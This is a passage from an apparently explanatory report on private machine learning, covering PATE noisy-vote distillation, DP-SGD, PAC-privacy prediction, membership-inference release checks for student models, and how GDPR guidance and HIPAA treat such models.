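| Average single teacher | 83.86% | 83.18% |
| Noisy vote of 250 teachers | 93.18% | 87.79% |
| Student | 98.00% | 90.66% |
| Model trained on all the private data, without privacy | 99.18% | 92.80% |

The MNIST student used 100 labels, with ε = 2.04 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The SVHN student used 1,000, with ε = 8.19 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Cutting the SVHN labels to 500 lowered ε to 5.04 but also lowered accuracy to 82.72%. Increasing the MNIST labels from 100 to 1,000 raised ε to 8.03 but raised accuracy only to 98.10%. Papernot and colleagues tested the MNIST students on only 1,000 images, so the student with more labels classified just one more image correctly.

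Both students were more accurate than the votes they were trained on. Random errors in the labels partly average out during training, but the students were also more accurate than the votes when Papernot and colleagues added no noise. Most of the remaining advantage probably came from unlabelled images. The MNIST student had 9,000 public images, and the teachers labelled only 100 of them. It trained alongside a generator of fake images and learned to tell real digits from fake ones as well as to tell the digits apart. The unlabelled images helped it learn which digits look alike.

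Papernot and colleagues warn that this may work less well on medical data, whose categories are less visually distinct than digits. They also tested two tables of personal records, using random forests for the teachers and students and 500 labels for each student. On census data, the student predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 with 83% accuracy at ε = 2.66, compared with 85% without privacy. On hospital records of diabetic patients, the student predicted readmission within 30 days with 93.94% accuracy at ε = 1.44, compared with 93.81% without privacy, so privacy did not measurably reduce accuracy there.

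They also looked for other ways to use fewer labels. Releasing the average of the teachers' soft labels made the student somewhat more accurate, but not enough to justify revealing all the probabilities. Having the teachers label the inputs on which the student was least confident worked better, raising accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points over labelling the same number of arbitrary inputs. Training the student on the unlabelled images as well worked best.

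### Ranking documents with one teacher and with three

Dehghani and colleagues tested mimic learning on a search task, first without any privacy protection. A neural network ranked documents by scoring how relevant each one was to a query. The students were smaller than their teachers, with hidden layers of 128 units instead of 512.

One kind of teacher learned from human relevance judgments for 250 queries, using fivefold cross-validation. The other learned from 3 million queries from an AOL search log, with labels from BM25, a standard formula based on matching words. Each teacher then labelled another 3 million AOL queries for its student.

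To test PATE, they divided 3 million queries equally among three teachers and trained students on the combined predictions, with and without noise. They evaluated all the rankers on the 250 judged queries using three metrics. Mean average precision (MAP) is higher when relevant documents rank ahead of irrelevant ones. P@20 is the share of the top 20 results that are relevant, and nDCG@20 gives more weight to relevant results near the top of those 20.

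| Ranker | MAP | P@20 | nDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher trained on human judgments | 0.1814 | 0.2888 | 0.3419 |
| Its student | 0.2256 | 0.3111 | 0.3891 |
| Teacher trained on BM25 labels | 0.2716 | 0.3664 | 0.4109 |
| Its student | 0.2701 | 0.3562 | 0.4145 |
| Average of three teachers | 0.2566 | 0.3300 | 0.3836 |
| Combined teachers, no noise | 0.2380 | 0.3055 | 0.3702 |
| Student of these, no noise | 0.2337 | 0.3192 | 0.3717 |
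| Combined teachers, with noise | 0.2110 | 0.2868 | 0.3407 |
| Student of these, with noise | 0.2255 | 0.2984 | 0.3559 |

The student performed about as well as its teacher when the teacher was trained on BM25 labels, and much better than its teacher when the labels were human judgments. Dehghani and colleagues explain that the large teacher had overfitted the few judged queries, while the student's training smoothed out some of the teacher's mistakes.

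However, the BM25 experiment is a weak test of sharing private knowledge, because anyone can apply BM25 to public queries and get similar labels without a private teacher. It mainly shows that one neural ranker can copy another.

The student trained with three teachers and noise had a MAP about 17% lower than the student trained with one BM25 teacher. Noise caused only part of this drop, since the combined teachers did worse than the average single teacher even without it. Each of the three had also trained on only a million queries.

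Dehghani and colleagues give no ε and leave formal privacy statements to future work. They set the noise parameter to 0.05, citing PATE for the claim that this gives a low privacy risk. If they meant γ = 0.05, the noise had a scale of 20, while three teachers can produce a lead of at most three votes. A unanimous vote on which of two documents is more relevant would then come out wrong 46% of the time, and the results reported for the noisy vote look too good for that error rate.

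They may instead have added noise of scale 0.05 to each teacher's score, which lies between −1 and 1. This would also explain why they set the parameter to zero for no noise, since γ = 0 would mean infinite noise. But one record could then move a teacher's score by as much as 2, or 40 times the noise scale, so ε could be as high as 40 for a single score, far too high for a useful guarantee.

The underlying problem is the number of teachers. The lemma requires γΔ to be about 5.2 to keep a rival label's chance of winning at 1%. With a lead of 150 votes, each label then has an ε of 0.07. With three teachers, the lead is three votes only when they all agree, and even then each label has an ε of about 3.5.

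### Better noise and fewer wasted labels

Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values much less often. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each count, a rival that trails by Δ votes overtakes the leader with probability

½ erfc(Δ / 2σ),

where erfc is the complementary error function, which measures the tail of a bell curve. When the lead is four times the noise scale, a rival wins 2.7% of the time with Laplace noise and 0.23% with Gaussian noise. When the lead is eight times the scale, the figures are 0.08% and less than one in a hundred million. (The paper's own rough example puts the Gaussian figure for the smaller lead at about one in ten million, which does not match its formula.)

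The difference matters most when there are many classes, because each one is another chance for noise to produce the wrong winner. Suppose one of 150 classes leads every other by about 200 votes and the noise has a scale of 20. The chance of a wrong label is then up to 2% with Laplace noise but less than one in a billion with Gaussian noise. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) later tested a family of noise shapes that includes both and found Gaussian noise close to the best for choosing the right winner.

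Papernot and colleagues also stopped releasing labels when the teachers disagreed. Close votes have the highest privacy cost and are the most likely to be wrong, so the student loses little by going without them. But a refusal also reveals something about the votes, so the decision needs noise too:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the highest vote count and compare the result with a threshold.
2. If it falls short, release no label.
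3. If it reaches the threshold, add fresh, smaller noise to all the counts and release the winner.

One setting used 5,000 teachers, a threshold of 3,500 votes and noise with a standard deviation of 1,500 for the check. A unanimous vote passes this check about 84% of the time, and a class with only 2,500 votes passes about 25% of the time. The check adds to the privacy loss on every input, but the heavy noise keeps each addition small.

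Their last change avoids using the privacy budget on labels the student can already predict. The owner multiplies the student's predicted probabilities for an input by the number of teachers and subtracts the results from the vote counts. If 4,800 of 5,000 teachers choose a class to which the student gives a probability of 0.95, the difference is 50 votes. That will probably fall below the threshold, so the student trains on its own confident prediction instead of a teacher label. If the student had given the class a probability of 0.10, the difference would have been 4,300 votes, and the teachers would probably have supplied the label. The student's probabilities need no protection because it has trained only on public inputs and protected labels.

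The table compares these changes with the original method. "Selective" means Gaussian noise with refusals, and "interactive" adds the comparison with the student.

| Data | Method | Labels released | ε | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Selective | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | Original | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
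| SVHN | Selective | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Census | Original | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Census | Selective | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Glyph | Original | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Selective | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Interactive | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

Glyph is the hardest test. It contains images of 150 characters in many computer fonts. Some characters are five times as common as others, and at least 10% of the images have wrong labels. Papernot and colleagues divided about 65 million private images among 5,000 teachers, 13,000 each. With the selective method, the student released at ε = 2.03 was 6.7 percentage points less accurate than the model without privacy. For the same noise, an analysis that didn't account for agreement among the teachers would have given an ε of about 10.

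Noise does not explain the whole gap. A model trained on 200,000 labels, far more than any of these students had, was only 77% accurate. Papernot and colleagues attribute this mainly to the uneven classes, since a student needs many labels to see enough examples of the rare ones.

Withholding a label when the teachers' vote is close can even make the remaining labels better for training than unprotected ones. In some experiments, students trained on the protected labels almost always outperformed students trained on the same number of unprotected labels.

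### What splitting the records costs

Using more teachers allows more noise in the vote, but leaves each teacher with fewer training records. The original experiments with 250 teachers trained each digit classifier on about 240 images. If Dana-Farber divided its imaging data among the same number of teachers, each would train on about 120 reports from ten patients. Starting from a public language model would help, but ten patients cannot cover many kinds of cancer or treatment.

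The number of labels is an even bigger obstacle. Dana-Farber's student learned from ten answers for each of 217,642 reports, and PATE holds a separate vote for each answer. With the noise from the original experiments, the simple calculation gives an ε above 20,000. Strong consensus among the teachers would reduce this greatly, but an owner who wants a small ε should plan for only hundreds or thousands of labels and have the student also learn from unlabelled documents.

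The method works least well for rare cases. Only 24 of Dana-Farber's patients with imaging reports were under 30, so at least 226 of 250 teachers would have trained on none of them. If those patients' reports differ from other people's, the teachers may disagree and leave a report unlabeled, or confidently agree on a wrong label. Removing the noise from the votes would not solve this, because the relevant examples would still be scattered across a few teachers. Limiting each patient's influence protects the privacy of unusual patients, but it also prevents the student from learning much from them.

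Some later methods try to get more out of the same records. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) mentions a version of PATE that uses nearest neighbours to avoid splitting the data. *Individualized PATE* (Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues, 2022) lets people choose different levels of protection, whereas ordinary PATE has to apply the strictest person's ε to everyone. Its methods either use records with looser requirements to train more teachers or give more weight to the votes of teachers trained on those records.

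In one test, 34% of the records had a limit of ε = 1, 43% had ε = 2 and 23% had ε = 3. Ordinary PATE could release about 365 labels for MNIST and 90 for SVHN before reaching the strictest limit. Individual limits raised these figures to roughly 1,300 and 400. Mühl and colleagues warn that an organisation could pressure people into accepting weak protection. They suggest that people choose between levels such as "high" and "low", while a regulator or ethics committee sets the ε for each level.

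### What theory guarantees about accuracy

PATE's privacy guarantee holds for any teachers, even useless ones, but guaranteeing accuracy requires assumptions about the data. Bassily and colleagues proved accuracy guarantees for a variant that uses almost none of the privacy budget on votes where the top answer leads by a large margin.

Their method calculates how many votes would have to change to produce a different winner. It adds Laplace noise to that number and compares the result with a noisy threshold. If the result is above the threshold, the owner releases the winner without adding noise to the counts, because no single record could have changed it. Otherwise the owner refuses to answer. The process stops after a fixed number R of refusals. For a given ε, the number of teachers must grow with √R but only logarithmically with the total number of labels, which helps when most votes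 are clear.

Let d be the VC dimension of the set of possible models, a measure of how flexible they are, and let α be the target error. Suppose that one of the models is always right and that ε is fixed. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Bassily and colleagues prove that the student's error is at most a constant times α if the owner has about

d^(3/2) / α^(3/2) private records and d / α² public inputs.

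If even the best model makes some mistakes, the number of private records needed rises to about d^(3/2)/α^(5/2), and the student's error is at most a constant times the sum of α and the best model's error. Halving α therefore takes about 2.8 times as many private records when the best model makes no mistakes, and 5.7 times as many when it makes some.

Liu and colleagues point out that the second guarantee can be too loose to be useful. In their version, the limit on the student's error includes 13 times the best model's error. If the best model is wrong on more than about 3.8% of inputs, the limit is above 50%, which is no better than guessing. Yet on census data, where the model without privacy was wrong 15% of the time, PATE's student came within about two percentage points of that error rate.

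Their explanation is that the teachers do not need to agree on the truth. It is enough that most of them agree with the best available model. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens if few inputs have labels close to a coin flip. In the most favourable case, where chance flips each label at a rate safely below one half, the student's error exceeds the best model's by at most about α with

d^(3/2) / (αε) private records and d / α public inputs.

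Halving α now takes only twice as many of each, and halving ε also takes twice as many private records. The requirement grows faster when more inputs are near a coin flip.

No such result holds for all data, because a majority can be worse than its members. Suppose there are four equally common scan reports and three equally numerous kinds of teacher. Every teacher reads the first report correctly. Each kind reads only one other report correctly, a different one for each kind. Every teacher is right on half the reports, but the majority is right only on the first, so voting raises the error from 50% to 75%, and adding more teachers makes this outcome more certain.

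Voting works very well when each teacher is more likely than not to be right on every input and the teachers' errors are independent. If each teacher has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 250 teachers is wrong less than 0.7% of the time, before any noise is added.

The formal results show how the requirements grow, but the constants are too large for planning. For 1,000 labels, ten refusals, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Bassily and colleagues' formula requires about 33,000 teachers. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary Gaussian voting worked better than this variant on datasets of realistic size. They also let the student choose which inputs the teachers should label, and tested this on three datasets with about 100 private records per teacher. These students were significantly more accurate than students trained with ordinary PATE, with the same or less privacy loss.

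### Several owners and synthetic tables

PATE suits hospitals that cannot pool their records, since each can train its own teacher. But they may not want to show one another their models, and the hospital that needs labels may not want to reveal its documents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of private collaborative learning, describes CaPC, a method that adds encryption to the voting. The hospital that needs labels encrypts each document, and the others run their models on it but cannot read it. A separate party adds noise to the encrypted votes, and the hospital learns only the winning label. The encryption hides the documents and models during the process, and the noise protects the training records from anyone who sees the labels.

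Other methods use the votes to create synthetic records. In *PATE-TabTransGAN* (2026), a generator produces table rows, and each teacher learns to distinguish them from its own share of the real rows. The teachers vote on whether new rows look real, and the noisy results train a student. The generator then learns to produce rows that the student classifies as real. These steps repeat until the votes have used up the chosen ε, and the owner can then release the generator.

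Such systems have many parts, and mistakes in the code can invalidate the proof. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) cites research that found bugs in many such implementations, causing them to leak more than their stated guarantees allowed. An owner therefore needs to check the code as well as the mathematics.

*TabPATE* (2026) uses one pretrained model for tables instead of training separate teachers. The model can classify a new row after reading some labelled examples, so each teacher is the same model with a different part of the private data as its examples. The teachers vote on labels for synthetic rows, with Gaussian noise and refusals, and the owner releases the labelled rows for others to use as examples. The simplest version draws the rows at random from fixed ranges for each column, so creating them uses none of the privacy budget ε. The method can also use part of it to make the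 rows more realistic. Neither version needs public inputs.

### Text and language models

*TabPATE* builds on PromptPATE, which does the same for language models. The teachers are copies of one model with different private examples in their prompts, and they vote on labels for public text. The owner can then release a prompt that uses the labelled text as its examples. *Private Text Generation by Seeding Large Language Model Prompts* (2025) notes that PATE methods for language models still need public data from a similar field.

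Voting on whole sentences would rarely produce a winner, so teachers that generate text vote on one token at a time. Even then, many continuations can be equally good. Suppose 1,000 teachers all rate the same 100 words as equally suitable. If each picks one at random, the votes scatter as if the teachers disagreed, and a typical word gets about ten votes, too few to stand out from the noise.

*Hot PATE* (2023) solves this by having the teachers share random numbers, so that teachers with the same probabilities pick the same word. In the example, all 1,000 teachers vote for one word, and a new set of random numbers would probably lead them to another. The text stays varied, and each vote has a clear winner. Each teacher still votes without seeing the others' probabilities, so one private record can change only one vote, and the usual noise gives the usual guarantee. The method did at least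 as well as independent voting, and its advantage grew with the number of acceptable answers.

Longer text still uses a lot of the privacy budget because every token requires a separate vote. A 300-token synthetic report needs as many votes as 300 classification labels, although votes with a strong consensus use little of the budget.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) also generates text with an ensemble and sets the noise according to how much its members disagree. It guarantees PAC privacy, which limits how well an attacker can infer private data drawn from a specified distribution. Differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, so an owner cannot compare the two guarantees by their numbers alone.

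## Choosing a protection and deciding whether to release

Noisy votes are one of several ways to give a release a provable guarantee, and some of the others don't need a student. An owner has five main options.

| Option | Guarantee | Data needed besides the private records | What costs accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain student | None | Many public inputs | Little, if the inputs match the private records |
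| Student of noisy votes (PATE) | Differential privacy for the labels and the student | Public inputs, of which the teachers label only some | Each teacher learns from few records, and labels are scarce |
| Teacher trained with differential privacy, then distilled | The student has the teacher's ε | Many public inputs | Noise in training, and the student's departures from the teacher |
| Model trained with differential privacy and released | Differential privacy for the weights | None, though public pretraining helps greatly | Noise in training |
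| Synthetic records made under differential privacy | Differential privacy for the records and for anything trained on them | None, though a pretrained generator helps | The same ε has to cover every pattern that the records should preserve |

A plain student often loses the least accuracy. Dana-Farber's student, for example, predicted survival as well as its teacher did. But nothing limits how much a plain student reveals about an unusual patient. The other four options differ mainly in whether they add noise to the labels, the training or the records.

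### Training with differential privacy

Differentially private training limits each record's effect on every update to the model, then adds noise. In the usual method, DP-SGD, each step starts with a random batch of records. For each record i, the algorithm computes a gradient g_i, which shows how the loss on that record changes with each weight. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds the gradients together and adds Gaussian noise:

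Σ_i g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + N(0, σ²C²I).

The algorithm then moves the weights a small step opposite to this noisy sum. Adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C, and the noise added to each weight, with standard deviation σC, obscures a change of that size. The privacy losses from all the steps combine into the ε of the finished model. To protect whole patients, the algorithm has to limit each patient's total effect instead of each record's.

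Large models are harder to train this way because every weight gets its own noise. With C = 1 and σ = 1, the gradients of 1,000 records add up to a vector of length at most 1,000, while the noise on 100 million weights has a length of about 10,000. Much, but not all, of the noise cancels out over many steps.

Private training can severely reduce accuracy when there is no public data. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) reports a best CIFAR-10 accuracy of 72.32% for a model trained from scratch at ε = 1, compared with 97.37% for the paper's own network trained without privacy. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 43.33% at ε = 3 and 84.02% without privacy. Pretraining on the public ImageNet photos raises the CIFAR-10 result to 94.7% at ε = 1, so good public data can be as valuable for private training as for mimic learning.

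Pretraining on public data does not always offset the performance lost to differential privacy. When Lu and colleagues added differential privacy to the training of a pretrained language model, almost all the benefit of training on medical questions disappeared, even at an ε of about 8.

### When the student is unnecessary

An owner who has trained a model with differential privacy can release it as it is. Distilling it first leaves ε unchanged and introduces a second source of error.

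The owner may still want to distil such a model to get a smaller one that runs on a clinic's computers, or because the student may average out scattered errors that the noise caused. If ε is large, distillation may also make practical attacks less successful, although the proven limit stays the same.

PATE needs a student because its teachers were trained without noise, so the owner cannot release them, and every further vote uses more of the privacy budget. It suits owners whose best model is a random forest, which does not learn by gradients, and groups of hospitals that each want to keep their own teacher. A single owner with a neural network will often do better with private training, which uses all the records together. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which private training was more accurate than private prediction in many settings.

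Synthetic records make sense when the owner cannot foresee what users will ask. A model that detects progression has to preserve only the patterns useful for that task, whereas a synthetic table has to preserve the relationships between age, treatment, side effects and survival as well. Private training is therefore the more natural choice for one known task. Synthetic records also tend to lose rare combinations, because a pattern that depends on a few patients is hard to distinguish from the noise.

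### PAC privacy and private prediction

Differential privacy sets the noise for the worst possible dataset. PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy sets it according to how much the output varies across datasets the owner might plausibly have used. If a model gives the same answer whichever records it trained on, that answer needs no noise.

In January 2026, Zhu and colleagues applied this idea to a model that answers queries:

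1. The owner takes a pool of records and draws 128 random subsets, with each record in exactly 64 of them.
2. The owner trains one model on each subset and secretly picks one of the 128 to be the real one.
3. For each query, all 128 models choose a class. The more their answers vary, the more noise the owner adds to the real model's answer before releasing the class with the highest score.
4. The owner works out what an ideal attacker would now believe about which subset is the real one, and uses this to set the noise for the next query.

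The fourth step is new. An attacker can choose each query based on earlier answers, so noise chosen without accounting for what the attacker has already learned could be too weak. Zhu and colleagues prove that with their method, the leakage from separate answers adds up. If each answer reveals at most b of mutual information about the chosen subset, T answers reveal at most B = bT.

This total limits every attack. Each record has a 50% chance of being in the real subset, so an attacker who guesses is right half the time. After seeing the answers, the attacker's success rate p must satisfy

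p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)) ≤ B,

which for small B means that p is at most about 0.5 + √(B/2). With b = 2⁻³², a million answers give B = 0.00023, and no attacker can be right more than 51.08% of the time.

The table shows the accuracy at that setting. The middle column separates the accuracy lost by training on half the pool from the accuracy lost to the noise.

| Data | Trained on the whole pool | Trained on half, no noise | Private answers |
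|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 87.39% | 87.17% | 85.84% |
| Bank marketing | 91.98% | 91.69% | 90.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.37% | 95.80% | 87.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.02% | 77.79% | 56.11% |
| News topics | 91.61% | 90.44% | 79.25% |
| Film reviews | 87.10% | 85.13% | 69.10% |

Accuracy barely changes between b = 2⁻¹⁶ and b = 2⁻³², although the second limit is 65,536 times as strict. This is because when all 128 models give the same answer, the owner releases it without noise, however small b is. When they disagree, the noise at b = 2⁻¹⁶ is already so heavy that the released answer is close to a random pick from the classes that at least one model predicted. The text results are discouraging for hospitals, but Zhu and colleagues trained their language models from scratch. Models that start from the same public language model would probably agree more often.

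To allow unlimited queries, Zhu and colleagues trained a student. They labelled 210,000 ImageNet photos showing the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Only 58.66% of the private labels were correct, because these photos differ from the ones in the pool. They kept a label only if every other class was implausible given the known amount of noise. About 40% of the photos remained, and more than 95% of their labels were correct. The student scored 91.86% on CIFAR-10, and the limit on an attacker's success was 50.49%.

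That is four points better than the private answers and about three points below the 94.7% for private training with ImageNet pretraining. The comparison is not quite fair, since the student started from random weights and the other model learned from ImageNet's labels. It also doesn't show how much the private photos contributed, because ImageNet's labels cover all ten classes and a model could have learned the task from them without any private data.

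### How the two guarantees differ

Zhu and colleagues compare the student's protection to differential privacy with ε = 0.02, but the two match only in their limit on the average success of membership inference. Differential privacy also limits rare failures. The student's total mutual information, about 0.00005, would permit a method that reveals a person's membership outright once in about 14,000 releases, whereas differential privacy with ε = 0.02 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would permit that at most once in 100,000. Gaussian noise is unlikely to fail this way, but the PAC limit alone does not rule it out.

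A more serious difference is that the PAC guarantee hides from an attacker which half of the pool the owner used, but not who is in the pool. For a cancer hospital, membership in the pool may be the sensitive fact.

Suppose an annotator mislabelled one patient's report as "growing". When asked about that report, the 64 models trained on it answer "growing" and the other 64 answer "stable". At the strictest setting, the released answer is almost a coin flip between the two. If the patient were not in the pool, all 128 models would answer "stable". Someone who has the report and asks about it repeatedly can therefore work out whether the patient was in the pool. A student that learned from one answer per public input gives an attacker less information, but the guarantee does not cover this risk for the student either.

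An owner who needs to hide that someone was a patient should prefer differential privacy, because it compares the release with one made without that patient. PAC privacy fits better when belonging to the pool is harmless, as when the pool is all of a city's residents and the training set is a random half of them. But it requires training 128 models, which takes little compute for small classifiers and a lot for large language models.

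### The release check

A mathematical proof does not catch faults in the code, and a plain student has no proof, so the owner should test the finished student before release. The check has five parts:

1. Remove overlaps between the public inputs and the private records. If the release needs a formal guarantee, use a rule that does not depend on the private records.
2. Attack the student with a method designed for distillation.
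3. Report the true-positive rate, which is the share of members that the attack finds, at a low false-alarm rate.
4. Measure the same thing for the records most at risk.
5. List every use of the private data, including tuning.

The choice of attack can change whether a student model appears safe. Lu and colleagues tested one of their mathematics student models with a standard attack, which checks for low loss on the reference answers. Its AUROC was 0.516, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so an owner who ran only this test would have concluded that the student was safe. Their own attack scored 0.92 on the same student. For a student that classifies inputs, the closest equivalent to their attack is the one by Jagielski and colleagues.

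Testing an attack at a low false-alarm rate requires many non-members. Lu and colleagues used 512 members and 512 non-members for each student, which allowed five false alarms at a rate of 1% and would have allowed none at 0.1%. Allowing ten at 0.1% would take 10,000 non-members, more than three times the number of patients behind Dana-Farber's imaging reports. An owner with less data can report the result at 1% with a confidence interval. If the attack finds none of 300 members, it might still find up to about 1% of all members.

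The owner can test the worst cases with mislabelled records, as Aerni and colleagues did. The owner adds a random half of several hundred such records to a copy of the private data, then tests whether an attack on a trial student reveals which half its teacher trained on. Real outliers are also worth testing, although there may be too few for a precise measurement.

An attack can also expose a false guarantee. Rearranging the limit that differential privacy sets on membership inference gives

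ε ≥ ln[(true-positive rate − δ) / false-alarm rate].

If an attack correctly flags 30% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, ε must be at least 3.4. If the student's stated ε is 1, either sampling error explains the result or there is a fault in the code or the privacy accounting.

The list of uses matters because the privacy losses add up, and the formal guarantee no longer covers the result if even one use, such as ordinary tuning, is done without noise. Published test scores also count as a use, because the owner computes them from private records. If the owner keeps the test patients separate, publishing the scores reduces only those patients' privacy.

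Passing the check is a reason to think that similar attackers would fail too, but attackers with better methods or more information might still succeed. If the student has no formal guarantee, the owner has to accept that uncertainty, restrict who can use the student, or keep it private.

### What European law asks

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, does not apply to anonymous information, so an owner needs to know whether a model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent use of the law across Europe, addressed this in December 2024 in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The opinion gives national authorities guidance on models trained with personal data.

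According to the EDPB, models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, because the data can remain "absorbed" in their weights. Authorities therefore have to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data from the model itself and very unlikely that its answers would reveal such data, even by accident. In judging this, authorities must consider every means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

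Data protection authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can reach. Differential privacy and measures against overfitting count in the owner's favour, but neither is conclusive. The EDPB warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The owner's documents should ideally record who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority cannot confirm from these documents that the protection was effective, it can find that the owner failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

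It is unsettled whether the law treats a student that never trained on a patient's record differently from its teacher. The EDPB's opinion covers only models that result from training with personal data, so a hospital could argue that it covers the teacher but not the student. That argument has two weaknesses. The public inputs may themselves be personal data, as de-identified hospital notes can be. The EDPB is also concerned with information that someone can obtain from a model "directly or indirectly", and the teacher's labels are an indirect route from the records to the student.

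Newer guidance puts more weight on what a release reveals than on how the owner made it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a July draft open for comment until 30 October, set out three criteria: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something specific and meaningful about that person. The third matters most for models, which normally contain patterns rather than records.

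An inference breaks this criterion if it depends on the person's own data and could affect their rights or interests. The finding that people with a certain scan result tend to die sooner is general knowledge, even though it applies to individual patients. To tell these two kinds of inference apart, the EDPB suggests making the release twice, once with the person's records and once without, and checking whether the inference works equally well from both. For mimic learning, this would mean training one teacher and student with the patient's records and another pair without them. Membership inference and differential privacy use the same comparison. A student could pass this test when its teacher fails, but only by revealing less.

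The draft also supports testing the worst-affected records, because a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. An attack can succeed by identifying a single person, but only if the attacker has good reason to trust the result. Correctly inferring one employee's salary does not break the criterion if nobody can tell whose salary it is. A low false-alarm rate measures much the same thing, because it shows how far an attacker can trust a match.

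If an access agreement bans re-identification, the EDPB accepts the ban only as a supplement to technical measures and does not treat it as equivalent to a ban in law. Controlling access can still matter, because the same information can be anonymous for one recipient and personal data for another. A student model might be anonymous for a university with no means of identifying patients, but not for an insurer with matching records. If the university is likely to pass the model to that insurer, the model may count as personal data for the university too.

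Even if the student is anonymous, the hospital still has duties towards the original records. Training the teacher and labelling the public inputs use personal data to produce anonymous information, so both steps need a legal basis and, for health data, one of the law's special exemptions. The draft also advises owners to reassess anonymity from time to time, since better attacks can turn anonymous data back into personal data.

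Mistakes in protecting data can be expensive. Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that Italy fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million over data that was supposed to be anonymous but was not.

### American rules and dataset terms

*Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as "legal rather than technical" because it determines whether privacy rules apply to the data. HIPAA provides two routes, removing the listed identifiers or obtaining expert certification. Neither has special terms for models or distinguishes a student model from its teacher.

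A file of weights contains no visible names or dates, but the first route also requires the hospital to have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. That would be hard to claim if the hospital's own attack had identified patients. Expert certification suits a model better, because the expert can consider the results of attacks and who will receive the model.

The public inputs can have their own conditions. PhysioNet asks researchers to treat models derived from MIMIC as sensitive and to share them through the archive on the same terms as the original data. This request would apply to Dana-Farber's student models even if they revealed nothing about Dana-Farber's patients, because they were trained directly on the MIMIC documents.
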